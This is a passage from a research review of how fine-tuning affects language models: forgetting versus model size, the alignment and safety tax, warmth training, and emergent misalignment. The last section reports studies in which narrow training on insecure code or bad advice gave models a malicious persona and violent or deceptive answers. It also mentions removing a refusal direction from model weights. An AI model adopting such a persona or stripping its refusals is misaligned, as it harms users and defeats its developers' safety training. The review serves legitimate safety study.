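| Parameters | Average before | Points lost | Points gained on the target | Points lost per point gained |
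|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

The largest model finished at 47.4, below the 7-billion-parameter model's 49.1. It lost the largest share of its initial score, even after subtracting 20 points from every score to allow for guessing. The target-cost prediction is about the values in the last column, which are higher for the other models than for the smallest but roughly level among them.

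The weak point is that Riemer and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, at every model size, after choosing it from preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models often need lower rates, so 0.0001 may have been reasonable for that model but too high for the 14-billion-parameter one.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, later showed how much the choice of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with many combinations of the two. Two combinations differed by only 1 point in how well the model learned to use software tools, but by 9.3 points in how much general ability it kept. On science questions, the settings with the best target score gained 2.2 more points than a balanced choice but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere. At 14 billion parameters, suitable settings again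 gave similar gains with little or no forgetting. Bar-exam questions were an exception, as even the best compromise at 7 billion parameters lost 9.9 points elsewhere.

These results also weaken the case that training on a model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. Chen and colleagues had found that Llama-3.1-8B forgot badly after supervised fine-tuning on MMLU. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and did essentially no damage to other abilities.

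The size of the weight change does not explain why some runs forgot more than others. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not. Rofin and colleagues found that, at equal training loss, higher learning rates rotated the model's internal representations further from their original directions. Both findings count against the size prediction if size means distance in weights.

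*CapTrack* (2026), which compares many abilities, reports no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of them, although smaller models got worse at handling citations. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models forgot less. Qwen2.5-7B lost much less than the half-billion-parameter version on every language pair. So the claim that larger models generally forget more rests mostly on one measure that isn't corrected for guessing and one learning rate that may not have suited every size.

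### What a benchmark score can miss

A model's average score can stay level while many of its individual answers change. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0% because gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others. The fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

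Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's outputs. The experiments used one base model and varied the number of trainable parameters by changing the LoRA rank between 8 and 256. Forgetting rose with the number of trainable parameters and the number of training steps. But on each dataset, nearly all the runs fell on one straight line relating forgetting to fine-tuning loss (R² of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two datasets). Training more parameters caused more forgetting mainly because it fitted the new data better.

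Kalajdzievski concluded from this line that forgetting is unavoidable at a given level of performance. That conclusion was too strong, because the results on learning rates show that a lower rate can reach the same training loss with less forgetting.

Pretraining loss can miss forgetting too, because it averages over an enormous amount of text. A model could lose a rare language or a specialized skill with hardly any effect on the average. The loss is also a poor measure of whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

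### Mixing old data back in

Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data reduces forgetting because it also trains the model's other traits, which fine-tuning alone does not. Very little pretraining data is needed. In one run by Bethune and colleagues with 1% mixed in, the smallest model reached its best point after only about 600,000 pretraining tokens. The loss on the target text barely changed, and it sometimes improved when fine-tuning data was scarce. But if there is so little pretraining data that the model sees it many times, the model starts to memorize it and the protection weakens.

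Most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. Riemer and colleagues used public web text instead, one passage per training example, and cut the average loss from 15.4 points to 5.4 with almost the same gain on the target, but larger models still lost more. A moderate KL penalty reduced the average loss to 1.2 points and removed the steady rise with size, although the models learned somewhat less. The penalty is a simple constraint, yet it nearly eliminated the extra forgetting in larger models, which is notable if that forgetting came from having more abilities to damage.

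A model can also write its own replacement data. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as medical abstracts, fairy tales and code. They then taught the model a language for designing computer chips while penalizing any change in its predictions for this text, and forgetting almost disappeared. Riemer and colleagues had tried self-generated text with less success because their samples were not varied enough. In Marek and colleagues' small models, replaying old data reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did, but it could not prevent forgetting in a model that had no capacity left.

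### Which reading of n fits

If n in Fisher's formula is the number of weights, the formula predicts that the 1.27-billion-parameter model would be far more fragile than the 41-million-parameter one, but the larger model forgot much less.

Reading n as the number of behaviours explains why a model of fixed size becomes more fragile as it learns more, but not why larger models forget less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss and so presumably similar abilities. Effective dimension cannot explain this either if it depends only on the tasks.

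The ratio of behaviours to width is consistent with both findings. In the earlier calculation with random directions, changing one of m behaviours in a representation of width w disturbs the rest by a total of (m − 1)/w. Longer pretraining raises m while w stays the same, so the total rises. A larger model with the same abilities has a higher w and a similar m, so the total falls. When both m and w rise, as in most families of released models, the total could rise or fall, which would be consistent with the mixed results in *CapTrack*. This is an inference, since none of these studies counted behaviours or tested the ratio.

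Forgetting fell as Apple's language models got larger, as the pleiotropy model predicts, but it fell by more than predicted. The language models ranged in width from 512 to 2,048, so the disturbance to any one behaviour should have fallen by a factor of 4. When they were fine-tuned on arXiv text, the part of forgetting that depends on size fell by a factor of about 13. Depth, spare capacity or the lower learning rates must account for the rest of the drop.

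The pessimistic forecast, that larger models suffer more side effects in total, is still largely untested. Pretraining loss is an average, so it can fall even if the number of damaged abilities rises. To test the forecast directly, researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each model size, stop training every model at the same gain on the target, and count how many abilities got worse out of hundreds, including the rare ones that only the larger models have.

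## The alignment tax in small and large models

Training a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests can cost it capability, as ordinary fine-tuning can. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this alignment tax as

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights and θ_safe for the weights after safety training. A model that scores 70 before and 66 afterwards pays a tax of 4. The tax is negative if the score rises, which researchers at Anthropic found in their larger models in 2022.

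### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of human judgements. For one set, people chose the more helpful of two replies, and for the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters to predict these choices, then used the reward models' scores to train language models of various sizes.

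The tests were MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, two sets of science questions, a set of common-knowledge questions, and Lambada, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. The smaller models did worse on these after training. When they saw only the question (zero-shot), the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA. When the prompt also contained solved examples (few-shot), they did about as well as before training. Training on conversations with almost no code also made small code models worse at writing Python and large ones better.

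Two features of the experiment favoured the large models. The human judgements came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited that size best. The multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers, a format that Bai and colleagues found tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

They also found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL, where KL is the divergence of the new outputs from the old. This matters for the size prediction because, in Fisher's model, harm to a trait at its best value is proportional to KL itself. If both relations hold, doubling the gain in reward quadruples the harm, so a little alignment training does little harm, but each further gain of the same size adds more harm than the last.

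### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI's results from the same year do not show the tax disappearing in large models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, first on answers written by people and then by RLHF. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT models by a wide margin, but RLHF alone lowered scores on several standard tests. The table gives the changes from GPT-3 in points, with solved examples in the prompt:

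| Test | RLHF alone, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model's scores fell the most on all four tests, and the middle model's fell the least. Most of the largest model's drop seems to come from the reinforcement learning stage. Models trained only on written answers fell 12.2 points on SQuADv2 at 1.3 billion parameters but 3.9 at 175 billion.

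The learning rate may be part of the reason. Ouyang and colleagues searched a wide range of rates for the two smaller models but could try only two rates for the largest, and they picked the final models by human ratings, not by how much ability each one kept. The size of the reward model may also have mattered. OpenAI's reward models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models are more robust. A 175-billion-parameter model might have learned to exploit the errors of a much smaller reward model, though neither team tested this.

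Adding updates that make pretraining text more probable removed most of the losses at every size, with little effect on how people rated the models. One setting for the strength of these updates worked well for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the default failed to restore the scores, and it cut the reward sharply.

A likely explanation is that the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, which have little in common with French sentences or SQuADv2 passages. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material.

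### Ability and format

A test score can change because a model has gained or lost an ability, or because it has become more or less likely to answer in the expected form. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with something other than an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

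Solved examples in the prompt show a model what form of answer is wanted, so comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores helps separate changes in ability from changes in knowing what form to use. One InstructGPT test asks whether a text snippet is positive or negative. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised the zero-shot score from 59.2% to 81.7%, a bonus of 22.5 points, but lowered the few-shot score from 84.2% to 79.4%, a tax of 4.8 points. GPT-3 could already do the task with examples, and training mainly taught it to do so without them.

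Answer format can also exaggerate losses. On DROP, the largest model trained with pretraining text scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 in the zero-shot setting but only 1.9 points below it in the few-shot setting. DROP grades an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model gives those three words in a twelve-word sentence, the answer is correct but scores about 40 out of 100.

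This suggests another explanation for the reversal with size that Bai and colleagues found. RLHF may do the same damage at every size but also train models to answer questions directly. A large model would then gain because it has learned many answers that it wasn't giving, while a small model has learned few, so only the damage would show. Their code results fit this explanation, since putting a few examples in the prompt of a 52-billion-parameter code model without RLHF worked slightly better than RLHF.

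The few-shot scores are therefore the better measure of damage. On them, the larger Anthropic models lost almost nothing, while the largest OpenAI model lost a lot until its developers mixed in pretraining text, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Fisher's model predicts that any change to a trait already at its best value is harmful, so a gain means the base model had room to improve on the test and the update moved it partly in the right direction. Both conditions are plausible for zero-shot questions, because answering them was a goal of helpfulness training but not of pretraining.

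Truthfulness is another positively linked trait. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 19% to 52% in the smallest InstructGPT model trained by RLHF alone, and from 25% to 75% in the largest. Bai and colleagues also saw a benefit that grew with model size. But truthfulness was arguably part of the target, since they told the people comparing replies that lying isn't helpful.

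Helpfulness and harmlessness are negatively linked. Reward models trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Larger reward models handled the conflict better. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. This agrees with the argument from width, which holds that changing one behaviour disturbs another less in a wider model.

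### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three of these, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gives a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought. The researchers measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer:

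| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training Qwen to reason had made it less safe, since the original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts, a lower rate than s1.1's. Safety training with DirectRefusal then damaged s1.1's reasoning. Its average score across GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, which is below the 40.8% that Qwen scored before it learned to reason.

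For s1.1, SafeChain cut harmful answers by 29.6 points and lowered accuracy by an average of 7.1 points, while DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by 59.6 points and lowered accuracy by 30.9. DirectRefusal therefore improved safety twice as much and reduced accuracy about four times as much, as the quadratic argument predicts. But the two datasets probably push the weights in different directions, so the match may be a coincidence. SafeChain also lowered LIMO's GPQA score by 8 points without making it safer, which does not fit any simple trade of reasoning for safety.

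DirectRefusal may also have trained the models to use short reasoning for everything, including mathematics. That would be a change in how they answer more than a loss of knowledge. Training on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would test this. Brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar data does less damage. SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the table lost only 1 point after training on them, though it also became only slightly safer.

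*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) tries to avoid the tax by first teaching a model to reason about safety, then using reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check.

None of this shows how the tax depends on size, because Huang and colleagues' three models are all the same size. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the tax across languages, tests only the strongest model in each of four families, with sizes from 27 to 72 billion parameters. It leaves out smaller models because they follow instructions poorly in languages other than English.

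That study creates an "unaligned" model for comparison by removing from the weights a single direction associated with refusal. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its capabilities, so refusal, once learned, seems to be fairly modular, or separate from other traits. But the method probably understates the tax. If safety training had damaged a model's arithmetic, removing the refusal direction would not repair it, and the two versions would look equally capable.

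### Warmth training, model by model

The study of warm chatbots covers a wider range of sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues gave four open models the same LoRA settings and two passes through the same 3,667 warm replies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which updates all the weights. The preprint reports accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the four factual tests:

| Model | Before | After | Change | Change when the user states a false belief | Change when the user is also sad |
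|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7 | 70.5 | −0.2 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0 | 67.9 | −15.1 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 73.0 | −9.7 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 78.5 | 73.7 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 87.8 | −4.1 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

Accuracy loss did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The two mid-sized models lost the most, but they also come from different families. The two Llama models allow a fairer comparison. The larger one lost more accuracy on plain questions but less when the user was sad and mistaken. Testing only plain questions would have made the smallest model look unharmed.

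Changes in how often the models refused make these scores harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the analysis, except on the conspiracy test, where a refusal counted as correct. After warmth training, Llama-70B's refusals fell from 633 to 50 on the medical test and from 67 to 12 on the conspiracy test, so some of its new errors may be on questions it used to refuse. Refusals cannot explain the overall result, because Mistral-Small refused more often on all four tests after training and still lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

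Reply length also had a small effect on the rise in errors. The grader accepted an answer if any part of it was right, which favours long replies, and the warm models wrote shorter ones. Controlling for length reduced the average rise from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The controls show that warmth and accuracy are linked differently in different models. These are the changes in accuracy on plain questions, from Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint:

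| Model | Warm fine-tuning | Cold fine-tuning | Instruction to be warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |

In Qwen-32B, both warmth training and an instruction to be warm lowered accuracy, as we would expect if the model already contained a link between warmth and lower accuracy. Llama-70B became more accurate when told to be warm but less accurate when trained to be warm, so an existing link cannot fully explain the results on plain questions. Cold training also made Llama-70B more accurate, which shows that it had room to improve, so the direction of the update probably matters more here than the number of traits.

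*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites warmth and sycophancy as an example of two behaviours where training one brings out the other. The training data can affect such links. Cheung and Yang paired warm replies with disagreeable users instead of ordinary ones to test whether the safety problems they had found came from warmth itself or from how researchers build the data.

### Reducing the tax by geometry

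If side effects depend on direction, developers could try to remove the harmful part of each update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with orthogonal gradient projection. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient of a loss that stands in for general ability. In its basic form, projection replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s·g_r / g_r·g_r) g_r

If g_s is (3, 4) and g_r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and a small step along it leaves the general loss unchanged to first order.

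This removes the gᵀΔ term but not the curvature term. In Fisher's case, where the model is already at its best on the general tests, g_r is zero and there is nothing to project out, so all the harm comes from curvature. Springer and colleagues, who study how fine-tuning erodes safety, likewise conclude that protecting a skill requires methods that track its sensitive directions as the weights move. Mixing in pretraining text partly avoids the problem. The gradient from that text is also zero at the optimum, but it grows as the weights drift away and pulls them back.

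Another remedy is model merging, which combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging worked best of several methods Lin and colleagues tried for reducing RLHF's damage to translation, reading comprehension and question answering, though some loss remained. This may be because, under the quadratic argument, a model halfway between the original and the aligned weights should keep about half the gain but suffer only a quarter of the harm.

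Developers can also impose modularity. One method described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* is to freeze, during safety training, the weights that matter most for reasoning. This should work well if safety depends on few of those weights.

A more radical option is to teach good behaviour during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Training still rewards the model's other abilities while it learns the desired behaviour, so an update that harmed those abilities would raise the training loss.

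## Emergent misalignment: narrow training that changes values broadly

Training a model to do one thing badly can change its values, just as training it to behave well can reduce some of its abilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The result fits awkwardly with a theory built on random mutations, because the side effects are broad but are mostly in the same direction.

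### Insecure code and old bird names

The training data consist of 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, note that the answers never mention the flaw, so no example states a harmful intention. A control set pairs the same kind of request with safe code.

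After training, Betley and colleagues asked the models eight open-ended questions, none about code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a coherence threshold that excludes gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt give the resulting rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

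The 20% figure overstates the effect because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences that don't suggest a particular ending, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this sentence by writing that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. GPT-4o also became more misaligned on all six of their tests, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on the unfinished sentences.

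The framing of the bad examples matters as well as their content. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts, so that the flawed code is what the user asked for. When Drake and Eberstadt did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar drop in GPT-4.1-mini, from about 20% to 3%, but add that suitable prompts can bring the bad behaviour back. The side effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever is writing it.

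In a later experiment, Betley and another group of colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless data, archaic names for birds, and it took on the persona of someone living in the 19th century. One proposed explanation is that GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many texts by 19th-century speakers but none by people who take on a 19th-century persona only when naming birds. Saarikivi, commenting online, thinks this is almost certainly true and suggests that the narrower persona might take more training to learn. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tries to produce the same persona deliberately and tests for it with questions such as what year it is.

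### Larger models

Small models can become misaligned too. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on narrowly harmful data such as subtly wrong medical advice. Every model they tested became misaligned while remaining coherent. Drake and Eberstadt used the same medical data, updated all the weights, and found that a larger model was no worse. Averaged over three runs, 24.2% of answers were both coherent and misaligned in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 19.2% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

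Insecure code is a weaker cause of misalignment, and here size may matter more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, and compared the two versions of each model on a ten-point alignment scale. The gap grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). These are the open models in which it was statistically significant in at least one of two runs:

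| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |

Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the significance test in both runs, which led Schreiber and Goldstein to suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters. The threshold looks doubtful, since Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B and failed the test in one run. The trend with size is better supported. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

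Still, few of these models are very large, two are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, even after controlling for size. Every model received a rank-32 LoRA update, which can act in a smaller share of the directions in a wide model than in a narrow one, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from the fixed rank.

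A broader test found no clear relation with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

Δ = (r_after − r_before)/(1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5. The averages over all datasets and behaviours were:

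| Model | Average Δ | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

Emergent misalignment varies far more between model families than between sizes within a family. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided it only because LoRA could not modify most of the model's unusual attention layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset at a single learning rate, and none of their models is large enough to test for a threshold at 200 billion parameters.

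Other results on model size are mixed. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on insecure code misaligned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Coder about as often as the 32-billion-parameter one. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effect rose steadily with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. But that experiment repeatedly retrained models on their own answers to harmful requests, with the word "Excellent" as a cue, and measured how readily they complied. The paper attributes the trend to larger models responding more strongly to cues in the prompt.

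Larger size therefore doesn't clearly protect models against emergent misalignment, and the largest models may be the most susceptible when fine-tuned on insecure code. Forgetting, by contrast, fell steeply with model size in Apple's experiments.

### The size and rank of the update

Within a single run, more training usually means more misalignment, as the size prediction implies. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 and showed no measurable misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply over the remaining 32 steps. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate preserved 97.7% of its performance on the task and reduced misalignment by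 about three quarters.

When misalignment keeps growing after the target score has levelled off, the more likely reason is that the training loss is still falling. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually keeps increasing as the loss falls. Random noise is not a good explanation, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment against models trained just as long on secure code. Stopping early works less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after only 39% of the task, on average.

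Comparisons between fine-tuning methods do not fit the size prediction. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on insecure code changed the internal activations about 1.75 times as much as a rank-1 LoRA. Yet 10.4% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% of the fully fine-tuned model's. Drake and Eberstadt then penalized the distance that full fine-tuning moved the weights. Misalignment remained at about 1% even under the strongest penalty, which stopped the model from learning to write insecure code at all.

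In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI proposed that the rank of the fine-tuning update affects how broadly misaligned the model becomes. On this hypothesis, a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a new skill, so training amplifies something the model already has, a character who would write insecure code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, because at very low ranks the model learns hardly anything, and at very high ranks it can learn the skill without amplifying the character.

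Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three runs each. Higher ranks always learned the coding task better, and misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. But the overall rate was only about 2%, and most of it came from two of the eight questions, one about the model's wish and the other about making money quickly. Some misalignment persisted at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none. Models that had learned the task well also tended to answer in code, which the grader marked as incoherent, so some of the decline after the peak could be an artefact.

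Drake and Eberstadt found no peak in misalignment, which fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. It also fell among coherent answers written in prose, so the shift to code does not explain the decline. The two experiments may be compatible. At a lower learning rate, Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 model learned nothing and did not become misaligned, so the models at the low end of Cundy's curve might also have trained too little. Higher-rank models also reached a lower training loss, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the decline to rank and amount of training together.

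The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is better supported. In four further runs, 3.4% of 3,200 answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, although one of the LoRA runs showed almost no effect. However, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. The choice of method also mattered little with bad medical advice, where LoRA produced 25% to 29% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 21% to 22%.

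When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, lower-rank updates disturbed more traits than higher-rank ones. Rank limits the directions in which the weights can move, but a single direction can affect any number of behaviours, so a low-rank update is not necessarily modular in the way that a mutation affecting few traits is. Low rank may even make an update less modular by ruling out changes that would affect only the target trait.

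### A persona that training turns up

If training amplifies a character that the model already contains, researchers should be able to find it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in activation space. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features.

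They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after. They then tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from a misaligned model's activations to see whether this suppressed misalignment. Ten features had strong effects in both tests. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

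A small calculation shows how one such feature could change many behaviours at once. Suppose training adds an amount δ of the persona direction p to the activations, and behaviour j depends on the activations through a direction bⱼ. The behaviour then changes by

δ(p·bⱼ)

If pretraining has given a hundred kinds of bad behaviour an overlap of 0.5 with p, each rises by 0.5δ. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the average change across the hundred would typically be only 0.05δ.

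Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the model already had a representation of misalignment for training to draw on. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to undo the change, bringing a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment.

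Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can give it a broadly misaligned persona, even though it only has to learn the advice. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by adding a KL penalty on changes in other subjects. The general solution, becoming misaligned across subjects, lowered the training loss more than the narrow one for an update of the same norm, and random perturbations damaged it less. A training method that favours the largest drop in loss for a given size of update will therefore tend to find the general solution. The researchers caution that they have not tested whether these measures predict how other models will generalize.

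In this account, the capacity of the model and the capacity of the update have opposite effects. A larger model has learned more about people, so it should represent characters more fully, with more behaviours tied to each. Amplifying one character should therefore have broader effects. An update with more capacity should do less harm, because training has room to learn a separate solution for the target. Drake and Eberstadt's results with insecure code fit both expectations, since low-rank updates caused misalignment at 32 billion parameters but hardly any at 7 or 14 billion.

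Researchers disagree about whether there is only one such persona. Soligo and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed this for similar datasets, with an average of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, but found a similarity of −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

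Drake and Eberstadt found limited overlap between the persona directions learned from different datasets. After correcting for directions that all activations share, the cosine between the code and medical personas was 0.27, and the other pairs of datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated runs on the same code data gave 0.75 to 0.84. Their interventions show that these directions affect behaviour. Adding the code persona to a model that had never trained on the insecure code made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing the medical model's own persona reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%.

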